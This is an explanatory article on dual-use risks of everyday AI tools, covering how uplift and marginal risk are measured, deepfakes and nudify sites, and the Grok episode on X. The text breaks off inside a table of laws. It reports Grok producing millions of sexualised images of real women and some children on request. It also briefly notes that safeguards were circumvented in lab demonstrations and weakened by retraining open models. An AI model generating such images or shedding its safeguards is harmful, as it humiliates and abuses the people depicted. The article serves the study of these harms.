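# Dual use of everyday AI tools: how imitation, automation and code drafting can help ordinary people cause harm

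## What makes an everyday AI tool dual-use?

A tool or finding is dual-use if it can serve both harmless and harmful ends. Chatbots and other AI tools that write, draw, speak and program on request are dual-use, and more than a billion people now use them. For example, any office worker might ask a chatbot to rewrite a letter in the tone of a bank. A clerk at a small lender could send the result to a customer who has missed a payment, and a fraudster could send the same letter to a stranger with only the telephone number changed. Nobody could tell from the request which of the two had typed it.

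Researchers of dual use study harms ranging from fraud and fake sexual images to computer break-ins and biological weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with guidance from more than 100 experts, found robust evidence of harm from AI-made media, but the case for some other risks still rests on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. People wrote fake bank letters long before chatbots, so a criminal's use of AI does not show that AI made the crime possible.

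### From export lists to laboratories

Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, traces the term to export control, where it covered goods made for civilian customers that armies could also use. From 1949 Western governments coordinated lists of such goods to keep them from the Soviet Union. The European Union still uses a list, in the annex to Regulation 2021/821. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it runs from nuclear materials and lasers to computers and navigation equipment, and an exporter who wants a licence must name the recipient and the intended use. The system depends on officials being able to describe the item in advance and on somebody being able to state what it is for.

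Biologists widened the term to cover knowledge as well as goods, and misuse by anyone with hostile intent, not just armies. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), an American report that followed the anthrax letters of 2001, described a "dual use dilemma" in which the same techniques serve medicine and bioterrorism. Many methods for developing weakened live vaccines, for instance, also have offensive applications. The label "dual use research of concern" followed, for beneficial life-science work whose results someone could misuse. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, judged that this concept had failed to identify clearly which research needs extra scrutiny. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) nevertheless proposes applying the concept to the models behind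 chatbots.

Some researchers think this stretches the term "dual-use" to cover everything. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (2025), a survey of people who work on text-generating software, quotes one respondent who called the question ridiculous, since matches, hammers and kitchen sinks also have harmful uses. The paper concedes the point and appeals to the responsibility of academics, which leaves the objection largely unanswered. Hähnel's analysis is more helpful. On what he calls the intentionalist view, almost any object becomes dangerous once somebody means harm with it. Determinists look at the properties of the object, and contextualists at the social setting of its use. Hähnel favours the contextualist view but keeps elements of the other two. If properties and setting matter, the hammer comparison fails to the extent that AI tools have features and a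 reach that hammers lack.

### How a general-purpose model differs from a chemical

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task on request. According to the European Commission, the EU's AI Act similarly defines these models by their "significant generality" and their competence at a wide range of distinct tasks.

Industrial chemicals are a useful comparison because governments have long experience with those that go into both ordinary products and weapons. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, uses transparency, verification and coordinated enforcement to deal with precursor chemicals and factories that also have civilian uses. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that inspectors can visit declared facilities. They know roughly what to look for because a given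 chemical has a limited range of uses.

Nobody can draw up such a range for a model, because the user supplies the purpose with each request. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) called AI "dual-use in the same sense that human intelligence is".

AI models are also easier to copy than chemicals. Making another tonne of a chemical takes raw material and a plant, whereas a model is a file of numbers, and anyone with the file can copy it at once. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) draws the same contrast with nuclear fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure. The point applies fully only to open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, run and alter without the developer's supervision. Many people instead use chatbots that run on a company's computers, where the company can watch for misuse and close accounts.

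Everyday AI tools also take little training to use. Someone can have a letter rewritten by typing a sentence, whereas a chemist spends years learning to handle dangerous substances. Bengio and colleagues found that many tools for making fake images and voices are free or cheap, require no technical expertise and allow anonymous use. Unlike a hammer, which is also cheap and simple, the same AI tool can write both letters and computer programs.

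### How a model learns, and how it becomes an agent

Programmers wrote rules for older software to follow. Deep learning, the method behind current models, replaces most of those rules with examples. For text, developers have the model predict what comes next in a passage. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly changes the strength of the connections between the model's many small processing units so that similar predictions improve. These strengths are the "weights", the numbers in the file. After billions or trillions of examples, they capture regularities of spelling, grammar, style and subject matter. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model that, given enough romantic poetry, can both recognise and produce new poems in that style.

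The model writes the bank letter in the same way. Starting from the request, it adds one fragment of text at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far. The result is polite and faintly threatening, like real bank letters, because thousands of those follow the same pattern. In a later stage of training, developers reward the answers they want, penalise the ones they don't, and teach the model to refuse certain requests. But something in the request has to prompt a refusal, and a request for a polite letter about a late payment contains very little that would.

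An agent is a model connected to tools and run in a loop so that it can carry out steps, whereas a model by itself only produces output. If a user asks an agent to find and book the cheapest train to Lyon, the model writes a first step, such as opening a timetable page. Ordinary software performs that step and returns the result to the model, which writes the next step, and so on until the ticket is booked or something goes wrong. Bengio and colleagues reported that agents in 2025 reliably completed some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The strongest models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

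### Six abilities

These systems are useful, and open to misuse, mostly because they continue patterns and run in a loop.

Imitation is the most direct result of learning patterns. A model that has learned a voice from recordings can read aloud for a patient who can no longer speak, or help a scammer pose as someone's daughter and plead for money. Code is text with strict patterns, so a model can also draft programs, whether to track a shop's stock or steal passwords. The features that let a model produce patterns also let it find them. Hähnel gives the example of pattern recognition that can identify either cancer cells or military targets. In everyday use, it can sort family photographs or help a stalker work out where a stranger lives.

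The loop adds two more abilities, automation and trial-and-error search. An agent can spend a month chasing a plumber's unpaid invoices, or keep up conversations with a hundred fraud victims at once. It can also search by trial and error if it can check each attempt. Brundage and colleagues gave the standard example of software that looks for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that can make a program do what its owner did not intend. The same software can help an owner repair those flaws or an intruder exploit them.

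Finally, AI tools can give advice by drawing on the many explanations in their training text and fitting them to the person asking. They can help a student find out why an experiment failed, but they can do the same for someone trying to make a weapon. However, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), broadly suppressing such scientific abilities could hold back medicine, public health and defensive research.

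### The forecast of 2018

Brundage and colleagues anticipated much of this before today's chatbots existed. Their report grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford with specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism. They made three predictions about what would happen over the next five years or so if adequate defences did not appear.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) predicted that AI would expand existing threats. If a system does part of the work of an attack more cheaply than a person, more people can carry out attacks, they can do so more often, and they can target victims who were previously not worth the effort. It also predicted new threats, both from tasks that people cannot do unaided, such as convincingly mimicking another person's voice or steering every drone in a swarm, and from attacks on AI systems themselves. Finally, it predicted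 that typical attacks would become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI. It expected this last change because criminals had been forced to choose between sending a crude message to a million people and a well-researched one to a few, and automating the research and writing would let them send well-researched messages to many more people.

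At the time, this was mostly argument. The paper could cite no publicly documented AI-based attack, only demonstrations by security researchers, including a system that wrote tweets tailored to each recipient's interests and got many of them to click on a link. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues could point to criminal and state-linked groups using general-purpose AI in their operations, and to scammers who had used cloned voices to impersonate executives and relatives. For computer break-ins, the first prediction has so far held up better than the second. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged in 2025 that AI would very probably increase the volume and impact of intrusions up to 2027 by improving existing techniques rather than creating new ones.

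### What stops most people

A barrier is anything that keeps a willing person from causing harm. A tool that makes a task easier matters only if it removes a barrier that was stopping someone. The false bank letter shows that AI tools affect some barriers differently from others.

| Barrier | What the fraudster needs | What an AI tool can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Text that sounds like a bank | Draft it |
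| Time | Many letters, and answers to replies | Write and answer in bulk |
| Language | Fluency in the victim's language | Translate and keep the tone |
| Helpers | People to do research, build a website and take calls | Do part of their work |
| Materials | Almost nothing for a letter; a great deal for many weapons | Very little |
| Physical access | Sometimes a bank card, a telephone or a building | Very little |
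| Getting money out | An account that does not lead back to the fraudster | Little |
| Fear of arrest | The nerve to go ahead | Little directly, though it may add distance from the victim |

The upper half of the table covers work with information. Brundage and colleagues found that a personalised phishing attack, in which the attacker poses as a trusted sender, takes mostly skilled labour: choosing a worthwhile target, studying that person's contacts and writing a plausible message. They expected automation to remove even the need for attacker and victim to share a language. Working without accomplices also lowers the risk that someone will talk to the police. Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the EU police agency's assessment of internet crime, describes criminals who use AI to scale up their operations and increasingly commit crimes without being directly involved.

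The barriers in the lower half are harder to remove, but they are not absolute. Bengio and colleagues found it difficult to assess how far material barriers still hold back people who want biological or chemical weapons. These barriers were never as strong in biology as in the nuclear case. In 2004, the National Research Council already considered it futile to imagine that governments could physically restrict access to dangerous pathogens as they do with fissionable material. Criminals also still have to move stolen money, which they mostly do by means other than AI. eucrim's *IOCTA 2026*, a law journal's summary of the Europol assessment, lists privacy-focused currencies and services that mix transactions among the obstacles for financial investigators.

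The entry on fear of arrest is the least certain. Brundage and colleagues argued that AI could make people more willing to attack, because it offers anonymity and spares them the sight of the victim. They gave the example of military drone operators, who must still watch their targets and who frequently develop post-traumatic stress. Attackers who don't have to watch may feel less restraint. That is plausible, but it is an inference about criminals from the experience of soldiers. A person who plans a crime through a company's chatbot may also leave a record of the plan with that company.

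### Three kinds of user

How much this matters depends on who is using the tool. A 2024 NCSC assessment sorted attackers into three levels of skill. Highly capable states were at the top, organised crime groups, less capable states and the firms that sell to those states were in the middle, and novice opportunists were at the bottom. For harm by ordinary people, it helps to leave out the states and split the bottom group in two.

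The novice has little or no training in the task and no criminal contacts. Lack of skill is often the first obstacle, so an AI tool can in principle make a large difference. The novice still faces the other obstacles in the table, however, and may have a perfect letter but no idea how to collect the money.

Low-skilled offenders, by contrast, already buy ready-made kits and services from more capable criminals. Riehle, summarising Europol's findings for eucrim, notes that even the theft of digital assets has become a service for hire. Uplift from AI is the gain over what the same person could do with ordinary tools, so for these offenders it has to be measured against the kits they can already buy. So far, that gain looks small for software. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (2026), a study of AI in the cybercrime underground, found that vibe coding (producing software by describing it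 in plain language) offered low-skilled offenders little over scripts that others had already written. The practice spread widely there in 2026, but only already skilled people used it effectively.

Organised groups have programmers, callers and ways to launder money, so they rarely need AI to make a crime possible. AI saves them work, and because the later steps of the crime are already in place, they can use the time saved to harm more people almost immediately. A novice with the same chatbot would first have to set up those steps.

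## How can anyone tell whether AI has made a harm easier to cause?

To show that AI has made a harm easier to cause, researchers need to compare what people achieve with AI to what similar people achieve without it. Many studies leave out the baseline, which is performance without AI. A chatbot's answer to a dangerous question is not enough to show this, because the person asking might have found the same answer with ten minutes of web searching, or might lack the materials, money or nerve to use it.

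### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison central to the debate over open-weight models. It defined marginal risk as the risk such a model adds compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. For example, a model might give accurate information about dangerous pathogens that anyone can already read on the internet.

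Kapoor and colleagues use a six-step method. The analyst names the threat and the likely attacker, establishes how much of the harm already happens, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then gives evidence that the model adds to the harm, estimates how easily new defences could counter the added harm, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. Those six could not show by themselves that open-weight models had increased the risk, though they were not necessarily wrong.

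The answer also depended on the harm. The authors judged that the open-weight models of early 2024 posed a low marginal risk in finding software vulnerabilities, because intruders had used automated tools for this for years. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images, because users could adapt an image model to depict a particular person, and people without Photoshop skills could then use the adapted model.

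*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still relies on marginal risk, and reports that most evaluations still do not systematically measure models against a baseline. It adds that a comparison on release day cannot show how much harm will follow, because users may later retrain the model and weaken its safeguards.

Developers can also miss a large change if they compare each new model only with the AI tools already available. Suppose that five releases in a row each raise people's success rate at some harmful task by a fifth. No single increase looks alarming, but together they multiply the success rate by about 2.5. An expert interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) called this the "boiling frog" problem. Comparing every model with the same fixed baseline, such as web search without AI, avoids it.

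### Measuring uplift

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, proposed a way to turn the comparison into an experiment. They measure uplift, the gain over ordinary tools, in people's ability to cause harm. Their design has at least three conditions:

- People work without AI but with web search, documentation and whatever else they would normally have.
- The AI does the same task by itself.
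- People do the task with the AI.

Taking web search away from the people without AI would make the AI look more useful than it is. Testing the AI alone shows whether the people using it contribute anything. If people score 10 without AI, the AI scores 50 alone, and people with AI also score 50, the users are only passing on the model's work and their own skill hardly matters.

The main measure is a ratio:

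U = performance with AI / performance without AI

A U of 1 means AI made no difference, and a U of 5 means people did five times as well with it. If nobody can do the task without AI, the baseline is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that result as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the closest scrutiny, since the AI may have made a harmless person capable of causing harm. But in a small trial, a baseline of zero may be due to chance. Even if a quarter of all people could do the task unaided, there would be about a 6% chance that nobody in a random group of ten could.

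Readers also need the figures behind the ratio. A rise in the success rate from 0.1% to 0.5% gives a U of 5, and so does a rise from 10% to 50%. Among 1,000 people who try, the first rise means four more successes and the second means 400. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that a ratio allows comparison between tasks with different scoring systems, including subjective quality scores, but this is doubtful for many subjective scores because the ratio depends on where the scale starts. An improvement from 2 to 4 on a scale that starts at 0 gives a U of 2. If the scale started at 1, the same two answers would score 3 and 5, giving a U of about 1.7.

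### Good answers without uplift

A large trial shows how much a model's answers and its effect on users can differ. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested an unreleased model with 527 participants who had little or no training in the relevant science. Participants wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. Some had only ordinary internet access, some had the model from the start, and others wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had contributed to.

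The experts rated the model's instruction as at least as good as an expert's in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the type of weapon. But only the radiological plans met the study's test for "material uplift", even though the chemical plans had the highest share of expert-level ratings. Anyone who had looked only at the quality of the answers would have warned of a risk in all four fields.

Uplift counted as "material" only if, on at least one measure, the improvement was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. That test is strict, so a finding of "no material uplift" does not rule out some uplift. No one carried out the plans, so the scores are experts' predictions of what would work.

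### Harmless stand-ins

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to commit a serious crime and count how many succeed, so many use a harmless task that calls for similar skills. It is hard to know whether AI would help as much with the real task as with the harmless one.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scoring every task on features such as its complexity, the expertise and tools it requires, and how easily others could detect it, then using the scores to calculate how similar two tasks are. Researchers would check whether results on a safer stand-in for a harmful task predict results on similar tasks, and would rely on the stand-in only if it explains more than a quarter of the variation in those results. This is a low bar, since nearly three quarters of the variation could remain unexplained. The scheme is also untested, and the most useful check would be to compare the stand-in with the harmful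 task itself, which is the experiment researchers are trying to avoid.

### How strict should a trial be?

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that tests for dangerous abilities should put avoiding missed dangers ahead of avoiding false alarms, which is the reverse of scientists' usual priority. Overlooking a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe would do far more harm than delaying a harmless one. They recommend trials large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, and give a U of 5 as an example of such an effect.

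Few trials come close to this standard. Of the nine evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, four did not state how many people took part, and only one released its data. One trial by the developer Anthropic found a U of 1.7 that was not statistically significant, so a reader cannot tell whether the model helped or the group that used it did better by chance. Vaccaro and colleagues say that such a result should not count as evidence of safety. To claim that a model is safe, a developer should have to show that any effect is smaller than a limit set in advance.

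*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers claim a new effect only if chance alone would produce such a result less than once in 200 trials, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues accept once in 20. With the same number of participants, trials that follow the stricter rule will miss more real dangers. The rule makes sense for a scientific claim that others will build on, but less sense for a decision about whether to release a model next month. Trials would need to be much larger to meet the stricter threshold without missing more dangers.

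*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects formal significance tests for this purpose. After trying their procedure on volunteers, the researchers concluded that studies should describe in detail how AI changes the way people work, because regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Such descriptions help explain why an effect occurs, but companies do make yes-or-no decisions about release, and Gupta and colleagues' results were used in one of them.

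### A harm in four steps

Trials usually measure one part of a harm, such as writing a plan. A large effect on that part can mean a small effect on the whole, though the small effect may still matter, as an invented example shows.

Suppose that a fraud requires four steps, that each has its own chance of success, and that success at one does not affect the others. A novice has a 0.1 chance of writing a convincing letter from a bank, a 0.5 chance of finding a suitable victim, a 0.9 chance of getting the letter delivered and a 0.02 chance of collecting the money without being traced. The fraud works only if all four steps do:

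0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.0009

An AI tool now raises the chance of writing a good letter to 0.9 and changes nothing else:

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.0081

The novice is nine times as likely to succeed, but still fails more than 99% of the time. Collecting the money is the hardest remaining step. Even if AI made the other three steps certain, the overall chance of success could not rise above 0.02. A bank that halved the chance of collecting the money would halve the number of successful frauds, however good the letters were.

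But if 100,000 people each try once, the number of successes rises from 90 to 810. That is 720 more victims, even though almost everyone who uses the tool still fails. If the tool also leads more people to try, the number grows further.

In practice, the steps are rarely independent. Someone who cannot write a convincing letter may also be worse than average at moving stolen money. If so, the true gain would be smaller than the one calculated by multiplication.

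By the same arithmetic, a ratio can understate how much AI helps skilled offenders. Suppose an experienced group has chances of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, which gives about 0.36 overall, and AI raises the first to 0.99. The group's U is only 1.1, compared with 9 for the novice, but the group's chance of success rises by about 3.6 percentage points, five times the novice's gain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes a similar point about states and other well-resourced groups, which may gain less in relative terms but have the staff and equipment to make use of a modest improvement. It recommends reporting uplift separately for each type of user.

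The example also shows why researchers seldom test a whole crime. With 500 novices in each group, they could expect fewer than one success without AI and about four with it. Testing the steps separately takes fewer people, but the result then depends on which step they test. They would find a ninefold improvement in letter writing and none in money laundering.

### Where the evidence comes from

Trials are only one source of evidence. Others come from people who have watched real offenders or dealt with the damage.

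| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show | Whose interests may colour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | Whether access to AI improved performance on a set task | What real offenders would do outside the trial | Developers that test their own models |
| Developers' reports on banned accounts | That somebody tried to misuse a model, and how | Misuse that the developer missed; what the person could have done without AI | Developers that want to appear vigilant |
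| Offenders' forums | What some offenders try, sell and complain about | Whether a crime followed; what private groups do | Sellers who exaggerate what their tools can do |
| Police and court cases | What a particular person did, often in detail | How common the conduct is | Police who need funds; defendants who want to shift the blame |
| Crime statistics | Whether a harm is growing | Whether AI is the reason | Agencies and firms whose income depends on the threat |

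Randomized trials give the best evidence of whether AI caused a difference, because chance decides who gets to use it. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run such trials, and their experience suggests several reasons for caution. Students and professionals have to stand in for criminals, whose motives and limits differ. Researchers can test only a few routes to a harm, so finding "no uplift" on one route does not rule out uplift on others. Participants assigned to work without AI may use it anyway, which is much easier than cheating in a drug trial because a chatbot is a few clicks away. Developers may also change a model during a study, and one researcher noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests.

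Trials understate how much AI helps when people in the group without AI cheat by using it. They also understate it when they recruit people who have never used a chatbot, who may get much better results after six months of practice. Written tests can overstate it, because they leave out the physical work and the fear of arrest. No single correction works for every trial, so researchers have to judge in each one which error is larger.

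What people can do without AI is becoming harder to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI speeds up programmers by comparing tasks done with and without it. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The study therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI probably helps most, and METR believes its estimate is too low. Researchers who study misuse face a related problem if few volunteers can still work as people did before chatbots.

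Secrecy also makes trials hard to judge. Developers leave out details that might help an attacker, so readers may not know whether participants had a day or a week for a task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reports on chemical and biological risks, asks evaluators to explain how they chose and designed the task as far as safety allows. The tester's interests also matter. Amazon staff ran the 527-person trial with the firm Nemesys Insights on one of Amazon's own models, and later reported that an improved version no longer exceeded the thresholds. The company had a reason to want that result, although it also published the earlier unfavourable finding.

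Developers' reports on banned accounts draw on actual use, which trials cannot offer. But developers cannot monitor open-weight models, and *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* points out that they generally do not publish the data behind their reports. The paper also argues that alarming descriptions of AI can serve the industry by making its products seem powerful and attracting investment. A developer may therefore gain from describing a serious attempt at misuse, especially one that it stopped.

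Forums give researchers a view of offenders that no company has selected. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* draws on a collection of more than 100 million posts, though these represent only one part of the criminal population and do not establish that anyone committed a crime. The findings also depend on how researchers pick posts. For this study, they used an AI model to find discussions of AI-assisted coding. The selection looked rich and relevant, but by itself it would have given a "wholly misleading" picture. Random samples showed that other uses of AI were far more common.

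The authors are also sceptical of laboratory demonstrations, in which experienced researchers get round a model's safeguards and show what it can do. Offenders may lack the skill or equipment to do the same.

Court cases can prove that a crime took place, and a suspect's chat history may show what the AI contributed. But prosecutors do not need to prove that the crime would have failed without AI, so how the suspect would have fared without it usually remains unknown. The cases also cover only people who were caught, and may come years after the tools have changed. Crime statistics cover far more victims, but a rise after the release of a popular chatbot could have many other causes.

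Companies that sell protection have a reason to overstate threats. In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues stated in the subtitle of *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (2025) that 80% of ransomware attacks were "AI-driven". Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of the paper's four authors worked at MIT and the other two at Safe Security, a security company. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), the security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the paper gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI, and that it even included Emotet, which had not existed for years. MIT Sloan, the university's business school, took the paper down for revision. Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that AI use in such attacks was growing and that somebody should find a way to measure it.

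The paper's figure, 80.83%, was the share of attacks carried out by groups that used AI, which is a much weaker claim than the subtitle's. Even if the figure had been correct, it would not have shown whether AI made those attacks easier to carry out.

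## What harm comes from AI that imitates faces, voices and documents?

A deepfake is an AI-made image, recording or video that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. People use deepfakes to make sexual images of others without their consent, and to pose as a relative or a manager in a fraud. AI also helps forgers produce fake passports and receipts. The evidence is strongest for sexual images, which AI has clearly let people make without the skill they used to require. Older methods of impersonating voices and forging documents already worked well, so it is harder to tell how much AI has added there.

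### How a model copies a likeness

An image model learns from an enormous number of captioned pictures. In a common design called diffusion, developers cover each picture with random speckle and train the model to remove it a little at a time. The trained model can then turn pure speckle into a new picture that fits a description. Training also teaches it how faces look in general, such as how a cheek changes shape when the head turns. To depict a particular person, it needs only what sets that face apart, and a single photograph supplies much of that. Someone can also retrain a small part of a model on pictures of one person, and a handful of photographs is enough, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026).

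Voice models work similarly. In one common design, part of the system condenses a short recording into a list of numbers that represent how the speaker sounds. Another part, trained on thousands of hours of other people's speech, uses those numbers to turn any written text into speech that sounds like the speaker. Microsoft researchers reported in 2023 that their system VALL-E could imitate a voice from a three-second recording.

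Both kinds of model predict whatever the sample leaves out. The body in a fake nude is invented, but it can look real enough to humiliate the person depicted. Editing a photograph by hand takes practice because the editor has to match the light, skin tone and edges. The model learned to do this from its training pictures, so its user doesn't need that skill.

These abilities have many good uses. Jennifer Wexton, a member of the US Congress who had lost most of her speech to illness, addressed the House in July 2024 using a clone of her earlier voice. The makers of the film *The Brutalist* used a voice tool to refine its actors' Hungarian pronunciation. Dubbing studios can keep an actor's own voice in a language the actor does not speak, and people who have trouble reading can listen to almost any text in a voice they find pleasant. As with the bank letter, the request usually doesn't show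 whether the use is honest or whether the person copied has agreed to it.

### Sexual images made without consent

"Nudify" apps and websites turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, examined 20 popular, easily found sites in July 2024. Nineteen specialised in undressing women, and only half mentioned that users should have the consent of the person pictured. The researchers uploaded no pictures because they thought doing so would be unethical, so their findings describe what the sites advertised, which may differ from what the sites delivered.

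*The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025) compares the average cost on nudify sites, $0.64, with the average of $87.50 that people charged for commissions on Mr. Deepfakes, a forum for fake sexual videos that has since closed. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the fall in price, because the forum's customers were paying for a video and most customers of the sites want a picture. But the forum's customers also had to find the forum and deal with a stranger, while four of the 20 sites never required a login.

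The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies online abuse and extremism, found 181 such sites in March 2026, which together received more than 40 million visitors a month. Anyone who visited three sites probably counts three times, and many visitors may have left without making an image. Even so, the figure is far too large to come from a small community of enthusiasts. Most sites offer a few free images before they charge.

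Victims of nudification used to be mostly famous people. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on the anonymous forum 4chan, calls the barrier to making these images "remarkably low". Even so, 43% of the posts that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue collected from one 4chan board were requests for someone else to make the image. Some of the people posting may not have known how to make one, and others may have wanted an audience, since the institute found that public humiliation was a common motive.

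School pupils are among both the victims and the offenders. AlgorithmWatch's *Stop nudifying deepfakes* quotes a report in Spiegel that people made AI nudes of girls and young women at more than 500 South Korean schools and universities in 2024. Lakatos reports in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* that one in five young people in Spain told Save the Children that somebody had targeted them with a deepfake nude while they were minors. The American child-protection group Thorn found a lower rate when it surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). About one in 17 teenagers said they had been a victim, and one in eight knew somebody who had. The surveys asked different groups different questions, and victims do not always find out, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for teenagers in general, but both suggest that a typical school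 has several victims.

Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators* quotes an organisation that talked to young people about misuse of generative AI and found that some misused it for revenge or blackmail, and others as a joke. Few teenagers would spend weeks learning to edit photographs for a joke, but nudify apps make that unnecessary.

Figures on child abuse imagery have risen too. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it taken down, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. These counts depend partly on where its analysts looked, but a change in search effort alone could hardly explain a 260-fold rise.

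### The Grok episode

Until the end of 2025, people who wanted a fake nude generally had to look for a tool that would make one. Then, for about two weeks, users of Elon Musk's social network X could make one there using the public account of Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. They could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to change it, and the new image would appear publicly.

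On 31 December, Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Many users were asking it to remove the clothes from women and children in real photographs.

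At least three groups tried to measure how many of the images were sexual:

| Who counted | Images examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53%, of whom 81% were women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | About 65%, or 3 million |

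The three counts are closer than they seem. In AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), 81% of 53% comes to about 43% of all images, close to the New York Times figure. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, found a higher share partly because it included men and children. It also counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, a definition that would cover Musk's own bikini picture. Nobody can tell from an image alone whether the person in it consented, so none of the three percentages measures abuse.

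The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the estimate rests on so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. That range does not account for any mistakes in judging age.

Conger and colleagues point out that Mr. Deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. In nine days Grok produced about 40 times as many sexualised images of women, though a picture of someone in a bikini is usually less harmful than an explicit video. Users of the forum and the nudify sites had to find the service, usually pay for the result, and then post it somewhere if they wanted others to see it. On X, a single public reply was enough to request an image and publish it beneath the woman's own photograph, where her friends and followers could see it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue describes threads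 in which users made more and more degrading requests about the same woman.

Ease of use cannot explain the whole surge, because Grok was already producing images on request in December. On 31 December, millions of people heard about it from the network's owner, who treated it as fun. Some of them may have concluded that nobody would mind. The episode therefore probably removed some of the fear of consequences as well as the work, both of which are barriers in the earlier table.

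X restricted Grok's image-making to paying users on 8 January, and about a week later announced that it would stop Grok's X account from putting real people in revealing clothes. Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced images of leotards and one-piece bathing suits, and that Grok's separate app and website still made sexual content in private. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted 428,000 requests on X to alter women's appearance between November and the end of March, with the monthly number falling to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. Many users evidently gave up once the tool stopped producing the images they wanted, though press attention was also fading. Those who kept asking for two months were presumably the most likely to try a nudify site instead.

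Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States started investigations. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* reports that authorities in the EU opened their own almost immediately, under laws on online platforms and personal data. The American response took longer to affect the product. Bloomberg's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported on 19 January that Grok was still operating in the United States with little government intervention.

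### Is it only photo editing?

People have pasted famous heads onto naked bodies for as long as there have been photographs, and sceptics say AI fakes are just the same abuse under a new name. A strict before-and-after comparison is impossible because nobody counted the fakes that people made by hand, and visitor numbers for nudify sites do not replace that missing data.

The stronger evidence is that the people making these images now include schoolchildren and people who typed one sentence under a stranger's holiday photograph. Skilled editors could always make such images, but they had little reason to target someone else's classmate. It is also hard to see how X's users could have made 1.8 million such images by hand in nine days. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open-weight image models considerable for the same reason, two years before the Grok episode. The sceptics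 are right that this kind of humiliation is old, and that a convincing fake from 2005 could harm a victim as much as one from 2026.

### Laws against intimate deepfakes

Legislators have aimed at different people: those who make the images, those who spread them and those who supply the tools.

| Law | Whom it binds | Main rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US) | People who publish intimate images; online platforms | No publishing without consent, or threatening to, whether real or AI-made; platforms remove images within 48 hours of a valid request | May 2025; platform duties from May 2026 |
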